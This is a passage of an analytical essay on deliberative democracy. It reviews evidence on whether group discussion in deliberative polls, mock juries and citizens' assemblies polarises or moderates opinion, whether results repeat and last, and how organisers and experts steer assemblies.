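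The three measures also can't detect a biased briefing paper. If every group in a poll reads the same slanted material, the groups may all shift in the same direction without the members of each group becoming more alike in their views. Over many polls, those shifts could count as polarization about as often as moderation.

Two of the four authors had an interest in the outcome. Fishkin invented the deliberative poll and registered its name as a trademark, and Luskin has long worked on the polls with him. But they have made their data public, so a sceptic can redo the calculations.

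They also suggest judging other kinds of discussion by the same measures, because one with strong polarization "may not be much of a deliberation". Polarization is a sensible warning sign, but if it ruled out calling a discussion deliberation, then deliberation would by definition never polarize anyone. Spada and Ryan warn against this kind of after-the-fact excuse.

### Eighty studies that disagree

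*Deliberation and Polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 published studies, ranging from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Discussion increased polarization in 29 of them, reduced it in 31, and had no effect or no clear direction in the other 20.

Researchers in these studies define polarization differently. Some measured whether a group moved toward one extreme, as in Colorado, and others measured whether its members split into opposing camps. Another 24 studies dealt at least partly with how much people dislike the other side. Discussion reduced this dislike more reliably than it reduced disagreement about policy.

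The results varied a great deal with the type of study:

| Type of study (number) | More polarization | Less polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups (11) | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups (42) | 26% | 55% |
| Facilitator present (46) | 24% | 52% |
| No facilitator (25) | 56% | 16% |
| Political science (39) | 35% | 59% |
| Social psychology (19) | 58% | 16% |

It may well be true that mixed groups with a facilitator tend to moderate and like-minded groups left to themselves tend to polarize, but the rows overlap. Political scientists usually recruit varied groups, hire facilitators and hand out information, while social psychologists more often give a small group a brief task. A simple count can't separate the facilitator's effect from that of everything else political scientists do differently.

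Publication bias could produce some of the same pattern. Many political scientists came to the subject hoping that deliberation would heal divisions, while many social psychologists expected groups to go to extremes. If the journals in each field prefer the results their readers expect, the near tie between 29 and 31 partly reflects how many papers each field contributed. Giving the two fields equal weight would put findings of more polarization ahead, by about 47 per cent to 37.

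Facilitators may influence the outcome of a discussion by making sure that both sides get a hearing, but Caluwaerts and colleagues point out that they may also convey what the researchers hope to see. In one large deliberative poll, more than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests that overt pressure was rare, but participants can't report hints they didn't notice. A better test would randomly assign some groups to facilitators who expect polarization and others to facilitators who expect the opposite.

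Most of the evidence in the review also comes from short discussions. People talked for a day or less in 44 of the studies, and for under an hour in 15 of those.

### America in One Room

That large poll was America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in mixed groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions at about the same times.

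Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 of the 47 proposals, those on which the parties started furthest apart. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15 per cent of Democrats at one end of a 0-to-10 scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other, with most members of each party who took a position on their own party's side. By the end of the weekend, the party averages had moved closer on 22 of the 26. The examples below include one proposal, the Green New Deal, on which they moved slightly further apart:

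| Proposal | Democrats' average support | Republicans' average support |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 to 2.4 | 7.1 to 4.7 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 to 1.8 | 7.5 to 5.7 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 to 6.3 | 3.3 to 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 to 3.5 | 2.7 to 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 to 7.9 | 3.5 to 3.0 |

Closer party averages aren't enough to show that arguments changed people's minds, because people in a mixed group who just want to fit in will also drift toward the middle. But that pressure should move Democrats and Republicans toward each other. On the newborn bond, support fell in both parties, and Democrats ended up not far from where Republicans had begun. On refugees, Democrats moved away from the Republican position, while Republicans moved more than two points toward the Democratic one. Moving toward the middle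 to fit in would not produce either pattern. Democrats also raised worries about the cost of some of their party's economic proposals, which at least looks like a response to an argument.

Republicans moved toward the Democratic position on all five polarized immigration proposals, while Democrats became less supportive of several expensive programmes, so the changes did not all favour one party. Both changes could still reflect a slant in the briefing papers, and a single event with one set of papers can't rule that out.

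People who had chosen 0 or 10 became less extreme on average on all 26 proposals, but any change from those scores had to be toward the middle. The stronger evidence is that they moved significantly closer together on every proposal than similar people in the control group did. On the 21 proposals that had been less polarized, the parties moved significantly closer on only five, so the result is specific to issues on which the two parties begin far apart.

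Democrats' warmth toward Republicans also rose, from 19 to 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Republicans' warmth toward Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed. People who like each other may listen better, but they may also be more reluctant to disagree. Participants gave these answers just before going home, so the ratings don't measure how long the changes last.

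### Which part of the process changes minds

Two deliberative polls, one run by Farrar and colleagues in New Haven and the other by Sandefur and colleagues in Tanzania, separated the effect of briefing materials from the effect of discussion. According to Fishkin and colleagues, people who received only the materials changed their opinions little or not at all. The argumentative theory of reasoning predicts this result. But people in a discussion hear arguments and may also feel group pressure, so the comparison can't show which of the two changed their opinions.

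In 2009, just before the European Parliament elections, 348 citizens from across the EU spent three days in Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (David Sanders, 2012) compared them with a control group of 729. The participants became more liberal on immigration, greener and more favourable to the EU, while the control group changed much less.

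However, more than half of the change in all four measures of opinion on the two topics came before the first session. On a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to fight climate change even at the expense of growth, for example, participants averaged 5.87 when recruiters first telephoned them, 6.29 when they arrived and 6.65 when they left. By the time they arrived, they had received briefing papers and knew they would be discussing the subject with strangers, and an election campaign was under way. Nobody interviewed the control group at that point, so the data can't separate these influences.

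Sanders tested five explanations for the overall change: the people who came were unusually easy to persuade, they learned more, some groups had better discussions, members drifted toward their own group's average, or they heard arguments that clarified their thinking. Reweighting the participants to resemble the control group made almost no difference, which counts against the first explanation. To test the other four, Sanders used nine measures to predict eight attitudes, giving 72 possible effects. Only four came out as expected, about as many as chance would produce. His "brutal conclusion" was that the findings showed "nothing very positive" about why deliberative polls change minds.

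This result is a problem for both explanations, but the tests were fairly weak. Sanders had to measure the force of arguments by asking participants how useful they had found the experts, the politicians, the papers and one another. His test for conformity compared participants' opinions at recruitment with their opinions two months after the event, so it could have missed any effect of group pressure that wore off after they went home.

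Studies of what people said in discussion have found more evidence that arguments change opinions. Gerber and colleagues (2014) examined 13 small-group discussions from the same European poll and found that statements backed by reasons led to more opinion change. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (2015), Sean Westwood likewise found that well-justified arguments predicted change when members engaged directly with one another.

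*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, used language models to rate 6,232 statements from 116 online groups at American colleges. The groups discussed subjects such as a wealth tax and electing the president by popular vote. The models rated how far each statement supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified it and how new the point was. On average, opinion in a group shifted by 1.6 points on a 0-to-10 scale for each extra point of support on a 0-to-2 scale. Members who had said nothing on the topic also shifted, by about 1.2 points, so the change didn't depend on having taken a position in public.

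Group pressure could still explain that, since members also learn which way the group leans by hearing a lot of support. The better evidence for argument is that support was more strongly associated with change where speakers justified it. One extra point of justification, on a scale from 1 to 5, raised the 1.6 to almost 2.1. If members were only responding to how many people agreed, the quality of the justifications shouldn't matter.

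But the models gave high marks for justification to statements that included examples or anecdotes, so a vivid story would score well even if a tight logical argument might not. New points had no detectable extra effect, which is weak evidence against the idea that people polarize because they hear new arguments. There was also no control group, and some members may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing papers had already convinced them.

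### Who changes places with whom

Goyal and colleagues also propose a measure that ignores whether opinions spread out or bunch together. Suppose three people start at 2, 5 and 8. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but are still in the same order, as they would be if everyone had drifted toward the average. If they end at 4, 6 and 5, the spread is the same but two of them have changed places. Goyal and colleagues call this opinion mixing, and they measure it with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

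tau = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

Tau is 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, where one of the three pairs has swapped. A lower tau means more mixing.

They applied it to two large online polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants. Each poll also had a control group of more than a thousand people. Tau was lower among participants than among controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

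The effect was consistent but small. The median tau in 2022 was 0.296 for the control group and 0.248 for the participants, so about 65 per cent of pairs kept their order without discussion and 62 per cent with it. Most of the swapping happened because people give somewhat different answers when asked the same question twice.

Goyal and colleagues take the extra mixing as a sign of real reconsideration. It could be, but group pressure could also produce it, because they calculated tau across all participants and not within each group. Suppose one person starts at 4 in a group that averages 8, and another starts at 6 in a group that averages 2. If each gives in a little, the first may rise to 6 and the second fall to 4, reversing their order even if neither heard a good argument.

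The figures for spread are harder to explain by conformity. In the 2022 control group, opinions moved closer together on 69 of the 71 questions merely because people answered twice, but among the participants, opinions spread further apart on 28 questions. Members who were mainly trying to fit in with their groups would have reduced the spread. Answering twice may also explain some of the slight homogenization in the 21 earlier polls.

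### Whether the changes favour one side

Discussion might also push people in a particular direction without anyone intending it. The American judge Richard Posner suspected the movement for deliberative democracy of "a power grab by the articulate class", and the left-wing economist Dean Baker dismissed a series of public forums on the federal budget as propaganda. If deliberation has a built-in bias, the bias should appear as a pattern across many events.

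Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, examined 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly during deliberative polls. Coders who didn't know the study's purpose rated how liberal each statement was and how far it expressed other values. The researchers then checked whether support had risen more for some kinds of statement than for others.

The correlation was 0.02 for liberal statements, 0.17 for egalitarian ones and 0.21 for cosmopolitan ones, which favour cooperation across borders. Each accounts for less than 5 per cent of the differences between statements, and only the cosmopolitan correlation was statistically significant. The cosmopolitan correlation was stronger, at 0.43, among the 25 statements about matters of fact, such as whether free trade creates jobs.

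Gastil and colleagues had only 65 statements, so they could have missed a modest ideological bias. They also had only the statements on which opinion had changed, because Fishkin's centre hadn't published the rest. Still, a large and consistent push to the left would probably have shown up.

The cosmopolitan tilt is more plausible, since participants also became friendlier to immigration in both Brussels and Dallas. An earlier EU-wide poll, which discussed whether Turkey should join, didn't make its participants more favourable to the EU, so the topic may matter more than the other participants. Even a reliable tilt wouldn't prove bias. If people tend to underestimate the benefits of trade, a well-informed group ought to become more favourable to it. To tell learning from bias, somebody would have to check whether the briefing papers were accurate and whether they left out facts that pointed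 the other way.

### When argument seems to count for more

Discussion seems most likely to move people by argument when members disagree at the start, someone makes sure both sides are heard, people give their opinions privately, and the group doesn't have to decide anything together. The 80-study review supports the first two conditions, though the doubts about facilitators and academic fields still apply. Luskin and colleagues explain why the other two should matter. Members of a group that must agree have a reason to support whichever view is ahead, and a show of hands lets everyone see which view that is.

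Researchers have seldom varied these conditions one at a time. The Dallas groups met all four. The Colorado groups were like-minded, had nobody to argue the other side and were trying to reach a joint decision, so comparing the two events can't show which difference mattered most. But the Colorado members gave their final ratings in private and still polarized, so privacy alone isn't enough to prevent polarization.

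These conditions are much easier to meet for a weekend than for a year. Citizens' assemblies have to agree on recommendations, and members who meet month after month will learn one another's opinions even if the organisers keep the questionnaires confidential. If a long deliberation brings its members to agree, they become a like-minded group, the kind most likely to polarize on the next question.

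## Whether results repeat across groups and last over time

If good arguments change people's minds in one group, they should usually do the same in another group that hears them, and the new opinions should last after the participants go home.

### Three assemblies on one question

Between 2004 and 2007, governments in British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario each asked a citizens' assembly to find the best system for electing its legislature. These three assemblies are among the closest things to a repeated experiment in long deliberation.

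British Columbia and Ontario both used first-past-the-post, in which each district elects the one candidate with the most votes. Their assemblies ended up comparing two alternatives. Under the single transferable vote (STV), each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. If a voter's favourite can't win, or has more votes than needed, the vote moves to the next candidate in the ranking. A mixed-member proportional system (MMP) keeps single-member districts and adds members from party lists to bring each party's share of the seats closer to its share of the vote.

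Hayward (2013), in *Citizens' Assemblies and Policy Reform in New Zealand*, describes how each assembly ended:

| Assembly | Members | Dates | Recommendation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 160 | January to December 2004 | STV | 57.7% voted for it in 2005, but it needed 60% |
| Netherlands | 143 | March to November 2006 | Keep the existing proportional system, with changes | The government declined in 2008 |
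| Ontario | 103 | September 2006 to April 2007 | MMP | More than 60% voted against it in 2007 |

The two Canadian assemblies voted by large majorities for different electoral systems. In British Columbia, members preferred the single transferable vote (STV) to mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) by 123 to 31, then voted 142 to 11 against keeping first-past-the-post and 146 to 7 to recommend STV (British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, *Making Every Vote Count*, 2004). In Ontario, members preferred MMP to STV by 75 to 25, then voted 94 to 8 to recommend MMP (LeDuc, Bastedo and Baquero, *The Quiet Referendum*, 2008).

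The final votes make each assembly look more united than it was. Of the 25 Ontario members who preferred STV, at least 17 didn't vote against recommending MMP, presumably because they liked it better than first-past-the-post, even if STV was still their first choice.

Chance differences in who was selected are a poor explanation for the split between the provinces. STV won 80 per cent of the votes in one assembly and 25 per cent in the other, a difference of 55 points. Two random samples of these sizes from the same population would typically differ by about 5 points. However, each assembly is a single cluster in Spada and Peixoto's sense, so it counts as only one observation in a test of convergence.

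No two of the assemblies recommended the same system, but all three wanted some form of proportional representation, so whether they converged also depends on how closely one compares their answers. The two Canadian assemblies chose the same three values for judging systems: local representation, proportionality and voter choice. If each had picked three values at random from the nine on British Columbia's list, they would have matched 1 time in 84.

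The two assemblies had a good deal in common before they met. Both chose from values that officials had supplied, and both drew their members district by district, which LeDuc and colleagues suspect made members more inclined to favour local representation. Both also relied on volunteers. British Columbia's organisers sent 23,034 letters and got 1,715 positive replies, or about 7 per cent.

Expert commissions, whose members presumably knew more about electoral systems, have divided in much the same way. They agreed on proportionality, but New Zealand's royal commission and the Law Commission of Canada recommended MMP, while a commission in Wales recommended STV. The assemblies weren't independent of the commissions, though, because the Canadian report was on the reading list in both provinces and the Welsh one was on British Columbia's.

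The pattern resembles what Moorhouse and MacAskill expect in their discussion of free parameters. People who agree that seats should match votes still have to decide how much local representation to give up for more choice among candidates. A government may be able to accept either answer, since both would have been a large change from first-past-the-post.

### Why the two provinces split

Patrick Fournier and colleagues studied all three assemblies in *When Citizens Decide* (2011). According to Hayward's summary, the assemblies chose differently because their communities differed. Fournier and colleagues did not find that a few vocal members had driven the decisions, and the staff and academic experts did not appear to have influenced them.

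Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform described a "groundswell of opposition" in the province to the power of political parties, and some of the people who wrote to it wanted to ban parties altogether. Opponents of party power have good reason to prefer STV, which lets voters choose between candidates of the same party, over a system that adds members from party lists. In Ontario, some members from the sparsely populated north worried that large districts with several representatives would be hard to manage. Members there also liked that New Zealand had kept effective government after adopting MMP.

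The same New Zealand political scientist, Elizabeth McLeay, spoke to both assemblies, so her lectures alone can't explain the split.

LeDuc and colleagues are less sure that the organisers made no difference, and write that elites "still seem to matter". Ontario's members received the Law Commission's argument for MMP among their first documents, and it was the only reading that recommended a particular system. British Columbia's members received a wider selection. When the assemblies came to design their two alternatives in detail, staff in British Columbia advised starting with STV because it had fewer parts, while Ontario's members voted to start with MMP. Either assembly may have grown attached to the system it worked on first, a form of path dependence.

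The rules on the size of the legislature could have mattered even more. British Columbia's chair ruled out any change from 79 seats, while Ontario's assembly could add seats. Ontario's plan had 129 seats, 39 of them for list members, and would have cut the number of districts from 107 to 90. With the same proportion of list members, British Columbia would have gone from 79 districts to about 55. Assembly members who valued local representation therefore had more reason to dislike MMP in British Columbia than in Ontario, even if both groups valued it equally.

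Ontario's assembly also heard from former politicians, set up working groups on subjects such as women's representation, and took a shorter break before deliberating. With only two assemblies and at least six differences between them, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed. Shared priorities count against the idea that the provinces simply wanted different things, although people can share the same top three values but weigh them differently.

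A second, independent assembly in either province would have helped show whether the results repeat. Ontario ran a parallel assembly of high-school students on the same question, but it was not independent of the adult assembly, because the students gave the adults their report just before the adults began to deliberate.

### Repeats with the same case

Jury experiments are better controlled because every group can receive the same case. *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), which Schkade and Sunstein wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman before their Colorado study, covered over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members in total. Jurors judged a case alone, then agreed as a group on how much the defendant should pay as punishment.

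Awards varied more between juries after discussion than the individual figures had varied beforehand. If each jury had simply averaged six independent figures, awards would have varied only about 41 per cent as much between juries as between individuals. Juries also tended to award more than their median member had wanted before discussion. Discussion raised high ratings of how severely the defendant deserved punishment and lowered low ones.

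Amounts of money may be unusually hard to settle by discussion, because people can agree that a company behaved disgracefully and still have no idea whether it should pay $100,000 or $10 million. But many other questions of value also involve choosing an amount, such as how much present comfort to give up for people who don't exist yet, and discussion may be no more helpful there.

Another design tests the same people more than once. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) held online trials in which jurors knew one another only by pseudonyms. They changed the pseudonyms so that they could reconvene a jury on a similar case without its members realising they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although Hu and colleagues had expected from earlier research that chance events early in the conversation would lead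 the same people to different verdicts.

That is good evidence against one kind of drift, at least in short discussions. But Hu and colleagues found that the consistency arose partly from group polarization, in which the initial majority's opinion hardened into a consensus. A group that always follows its initial majority will be very consistent, but its consistency is weak evidence of what other groups would decide.

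Suppose 60 per cent of a population would convict, and every randomly drawn jury of 11 adopts the view of its opening majority. A jury that reconvenes with the same opinions will return the same verdict every time, but two separate juries will agree only about 63 per cent of the time. Two separate assemblies of 101 would agree about 96 per cent of the time, because large samples resemble each other more closely. A larger assembly reduces the risk of an unrepresentative draw, but it wouldn't have offset the differences between British Columbia's and Ontario's rules and reading lists.

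A commentary on the legal website JD Supra cited the online study as support for the claim that groups are more likely than individuals to reach a consistent decision. That goes further than the main result, which was a tie between groups and individuals. Discussion did produce more consistent results than adding up members' separate opinions.

Juries given the same facts may still reach different verdicts. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, real and mock, and found that the definitions of legal terms, the choice of possible verdicts and the structure of the trial, all decided before the jury sits down, had consistent effects.

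The legal scholar Heather Gerken has defended disagreement between juries, arguing that it lets people in the minority win some cases. Abramson rejects her argument because people expect a jury to do impartial justice as well as represent the community. Gerken's defence also depends on there being many juries, since the minority has no other case to win if a single deliberation settles a question for everybody.

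The German planning cell is one of two kinds of minipublic with repetition built in. In this format, which the sociologist Peter Dienel devised in the 1970s, about 25 people chosen by lot work through a fixed programme over several days. Other cells work through the same programme on the same question, with different people and perhaps different moderators. Organisers then usually merge the conclusions into one citizens' report, which helps a town council that wants an answer but doesn't show how often the cells disagreed.

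World Wide Views gives panels in different countries the same briefing material, questions and timetable. Agreement between panels from very different cultures would be stronger evidence that results repeat than agreement between two planning cells in Cologne. However, participants vote only after the discussion, so they may have agreed before they arrived. In both formats, a slant in the shared materials could also explain the agreement.

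### After the participants went home

The team behind America in One Room, the weekend of discussion in Dallas in September 2019, surveyed its participants and its control group again the following July. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 most polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were as follows:

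| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The weekend may not have caused even the third of the overall shift that remained. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants' movement over the whole period with the control group's, the long-term effect appeared to disappear. Most of the shift in opinions on health care lasted, but a pandemic had started in the meantime and may help explain this.

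Drop-out doesn't explain the reversal, because the average differences between the two groups in age, education, party and so on stayed about the same throughout. Of the 523 participants in the analysis, 491 answered in July 2020 and 463 in October, by which time the control group had shrunk from 844 to 710.

Participants' friendlier feelings toward the other party also mostly faded, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), the researchers' account of the experiment for a general audience.

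After the weekend, the participants moved back toward their original opinions. Under pure drift, the average shift from the weekend would have remained while individual opinions scattered around it. The return suggests a pull from their friends, their usual news sources and a bitter election campaign. The weekend may have had its own pull, but it lasted only three days, compared with ten months of these other influences.

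Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal doesn't matter much if the aim is to advise a government. They want to know what people think when the arguments are fresh, and they consider it natural for memories to fade afterwards. This is reasonable if the participants forgot what they had learned, since forgetting an argument doesn't make the earlier opinion wrong. But if they still remembered the arguments and no longer found them convincing, the later opinion might be the better one. We can't tell from the scores which happened.

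A year after the weekend, participants still differed from the control group. Among participants, 59.5 per cent intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 per cent of the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They had become better at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate, although they had not improved on this by the end of the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues call this combination a civic awakening.

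The gap in voting is probably larger than the effect of the weekend. Participants started out more liberal than the control group, by a third of a point on the policy score, and fewer of them had stopped their education at high school. Biden's support was about 15 points higher among participants than among controls. After adjusting for background, Fishkin and colleagues estimated that the effect through changes in policy views over the weekend was about 2 points overall and 6 points among people with moderately liberal scores. They got essentially the same results when they used official voting records instead of people's own reports, so exaggeration about having voted doesn't explain the results.

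*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports a similar follow-up to its online deliberative poll on climate change. In October 2022, a year after the event, participants and controls said which party should control Congress and how important climate was to their vote. Among those who considered climate most important, participants were 10 per cent more likely than controls to want Democratic control, and among those who considered it unimportant, they were 23 per cent less likely. Participation made no such difference for crime, which nobody had discussed at the event.

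People may therefore have connected their opinions and their votes more closely a year later. But taking part could also have changed who called climate change important. Someone who still thinks it unimportant after many hours of discussion is probably more sceptical than a typical person in the control group who gives the same answer. The two would vote differently even if the event hadn't changed how either chose a party.

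Whole electorates have also voted twice on the same question, though with far less deliberation. In British Columbia, support for STV fell from 57.7 per cent in the first referendum to 39 per cent in the second, in 2009. New Zealanders adopted MMP with 53.9 per cent of the vote in 1993, and 56 per cent voted to keep it in 2011. By then they had used MMP for years, so in both places the second vote favoured the existing system. An early decision can last because people get used to it, whether or not it was the better one.

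### Whether more time settles the question

Opinion in British Columbia's assembly reversed late. Gordon Gibson, who had designed the assembly, recalled that its members were at first "captivated" by mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), but that "over a summer of reflection, the view shifted massively to STV", the single transferable vote. British Columbia's assembly had five months between its learning and deliberation phases, while Ontario's had about two and a half. Gibson believed the extra time to think made the difference.

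He was not a neutral witness, since he wrote this in a newspaper column called "STV Trumps MMP" two days before Ontario's referendum. LeDuc and colleagues are unsure whether the break was a key factor. Hayward, following Fournier and colleagues, also dates the shift to the deliberation phase, not the summer. Fournier and colleagues regard the shift as an understandable result of reconsidering the options, which would make it an example of long deliberation working as intended.

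On either account, if British Columbia's assembly had stopped in the spring, it might well have recommended MMP, as Ontario's did three years later. The two provinces would then have seemed to converge, so British Columbia's further deliberation may have moved it away from Ontario's answer. With a few more months, Ontario's assembly might also have switched to STV, but by the same reasoning British Columbia's might have changed its mind again given more time.

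The other two assemblies settled earlier. The Dutch members decided near the beginning to keep their proportional system and spent the rest of their time improving it. Ontario's members leaned toward MMP early and stayed with it. So one of the three assemblies changed its main preference late. This shows that an assembly can still change its preference after months of study, but three cases are far too few to estimate how often that happens.

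Comparing short deliberations with long ones reveals little about the effect of length, because a weekend poll and a year-long assembly usually also differ in their topics, their members' commitment and whether they must agree on a recommendation. No study appears to have deliberately varied the length of a citizens' assembly. That would mean drawing several assemblies from one population, giving them the same question and materials, and randomly choosing which stop after a weekend and which continue for a year.

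A few assemblies can be enough to detect drift if they meet for long enough. In the toy equation, researchers who knew how much opinion varied by chance from day to day could detect drift about 97 per cent of the time with five assemblies that each met for 100 days, at a false alarm rate of one in 20. That would take 500 days of meetings on a single question, more than four times the combined total for the six Canadian and Irish assemblies in the OECD's 2020 collection.

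## How far organisers, experts and governments steer citizens' assemblies

The Canadian electoral-reform assemblies worked under rules and reading lists that their members hadn't chosen, which may partly explain why the assemblies disagreed. Such steering is capture only if an interested party sets the outcome, which is hard to prove. Researchers have mostly measured steering, which is more common before and after the meetings than during them.

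### Before the first meeting

Governments commission nearly all the assemblies in the best-known counts, but this is partly because the OECD's database includes only processes that a public authority commissioned.

Ramis-Moyano, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?*, used that database to find out who was in power when 226 European minipublics took place between 1979 and 2021. Social Democrats led the commissioning government in 42 per cent of cases, Christian Democrats in 31, Liberals in 16, Conservatives in 7, and Greens and the new left in 4. Social Democrats may have the largest share because they governed more of the places that hold minipublics. Parties on the left and right have used them, which counts against the suspicion that they are a left-wing device.

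The parties differed more in the kind of process they chose. Under Social Democrats, 80 per cent of the minipublics were longer ones, in which citizens write informed recommendations. Under Christian Democrats, 45 per cent were, and the rest were mostly events of a day or two that collected opinions. A government that wants to appear to listen without receiving a list of demands has a reason to prefer the shorter events.

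But Austria could account for most of this gap. It held 28 of Europe's 32 Citizens' Councils, which last less than two days on average, and Christian Democrats dominated commissioning there. If they commissioned all 28, excluding those councils would cut their share of short processes from 55 per cent to 24, close to the Social Democrats' 20. Ramis-Moyano and colleagues suspect that national traditions and energetic individuals explain where minipublics spread better than ideology does.

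The commissioner usually sets the question too, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with deliberation. According to *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026), abortion reached the Irish assembly of 2016 because an independent member of parliament made its inclusion a condition of supporting a minority government. Ireland's previous body of this kind had mixed politicians with citizens, but adding abortion to the agenda led to a new one with citizens only.

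A question can also settle part of the answer. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, compared 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies with existing government policy. The assemblies met in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and the city of Berlin. About 67 per cent of the recommendations went further than policy, 27 per cent were roughly in line with it, and exactly one was less ambitious. (The German assembly preferred natural carbon sinks to capturing carbon by machine.)

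Members may have become more ambitious because they learned about climate change, or because they didn't have to win an election. But Pfeffer points out that people asked for solutions are unlikely to propose doing less. The ratio of 67 to almost nothing is therefore poor evidence of how members would have answered a more open question, such as how much, if anything, the country should spend on climate policy. Elstub and Escobar also argue in *The future of climate assemblies*, drawing on research into Budapest's assembly, that climate assemblies don't always go beyond the status quo.

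### Who accepts the invitation

Only about one person in 25 accepts a typical invitation, and organisers try to correct for the skew this can cause. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent 30,000 letters and got replies from about 6 per cent. It then chose 110 people who matched the population on characteristics such as age and education, and on how worried they said they were about climate change. The French convention on the same subject balanced its members by sex, age, education, occupation and region, but not by their views on climate.

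Even the British method can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as trust in committees. CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British climate research centre, notes that some scholars question whether such groups can legitimately be called nationally representative.

The lottery can also fail. In early 2018 the organisers of the Irish assembly discovered that a recruiter for a polling company had filled seven vacant places through personal contacts instead of knocking on randomly chosen doors. The seven had joined months after the votes on abortion, and the recruiter seems to have been saving effort rather than pursuing a cause. But the organisers didn't notice until the new members had attended a meeting, and a recruiter with a cause could have done the same.

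### Experts and discussion leaders

Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* and found substantial evidence that experts influence both the discussion and the recommendations. Organisers invite experts to inform members, so some influence is expected, and Newig asks when it becomes undue. Members defer to experts more when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or organisers choose the experts secretly or from a narrow range. When members have plenty of time and hear experts who disagree with one another, they reinterpret what they hear and reach their own judgments.

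On Newig's evidence, extra time mostly helps members resist influence from the people who train them, though critics worry that more training increases that influence. Processes that allow more time probably also tend to have better funding and more careful organisers, so the extra time may explain only part of this effect.

Organisers often fail to meet the condition about openness. Elstub and Escobar describe research on British climate assemblies which found that the assemblies' reports rarely, if ever, explained how organisers had selected witnesses. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a panel was balanced.

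There is less evidence on discussion leaders, but it includes an experiment. In 2004, São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum on its economic priorities, including how to use its expected oil money, and leaders were randomly assigned to local meetings. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) found that who led a meeting accounted for more than a third of the variation in many of the outcomes. These were open community meetings, not assemblies chosen by lot, and professional facilitators might have been more restrained. But the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the differences between meetings to anything other than the leaders. Researchers could detect the effect only because there were many groups with different leaders. The same effect could occur in an assembly with one facilitator, but nobody could detect it from the results.

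### The permanent council in East Belgium

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people and its own parliament, has tried harder than most governments to prevent this sort of steering. In 2019 it set up a permanent system in which a Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses the questions and a separate assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot, discusses each one. According to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), the council's members are drawn by lot from people who have already served on an assembly. They serve for 18 months, and two-thirds of them must agree on a question. Parliament doesn't have to adopt the recommendations, but it must give public reasons for rejecting any.

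The designers expected politicians to interfere with the agenda, so they gave the council control of it. In spring 2023, a researcher asked 17 people about the risk of capture: two designers, four council members, ten assembly participants and one parliamentary official. Their fears differed a good deal from what they had seen.

| Point of control | What could go wrong | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
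| Agenda | Politicians or officials choose convenient questions | The council decides, but often follows its secretariat |
| Experts | The secretariat favours one side | The secretariat draws up the list, and the council has always accepted it |
| Facilitator | Subtle manipulation changes the result | People complained that one facilitator was steering, and the council replaced him |
| Members | Outsiders win them over | Nobody reported a case, and the council has never used its power to seek a member's removal |
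| Follow-up | Politicians adopt only what they like | The council asked the secretariat to do the monitoring |

None of the 17 interviewees described deliberate capture. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because they had volunteered to talk about a process most of them liked, and many had never considered the possibility. One council member admitted that if the secretariat manipulated the choice of experts, the council might well not find out.

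They did describe a gradual transfer of power to a few civil servants. The council meets once a month for a small fee, and its members find the decisions daunting, while the secretariat knows how everything works. The official was uneasy about having so much influence and glad that parliament was watching as well. Critics of short terms predict much the same dependence on staff, although here it arose from tiredness and trust rather than a plot.

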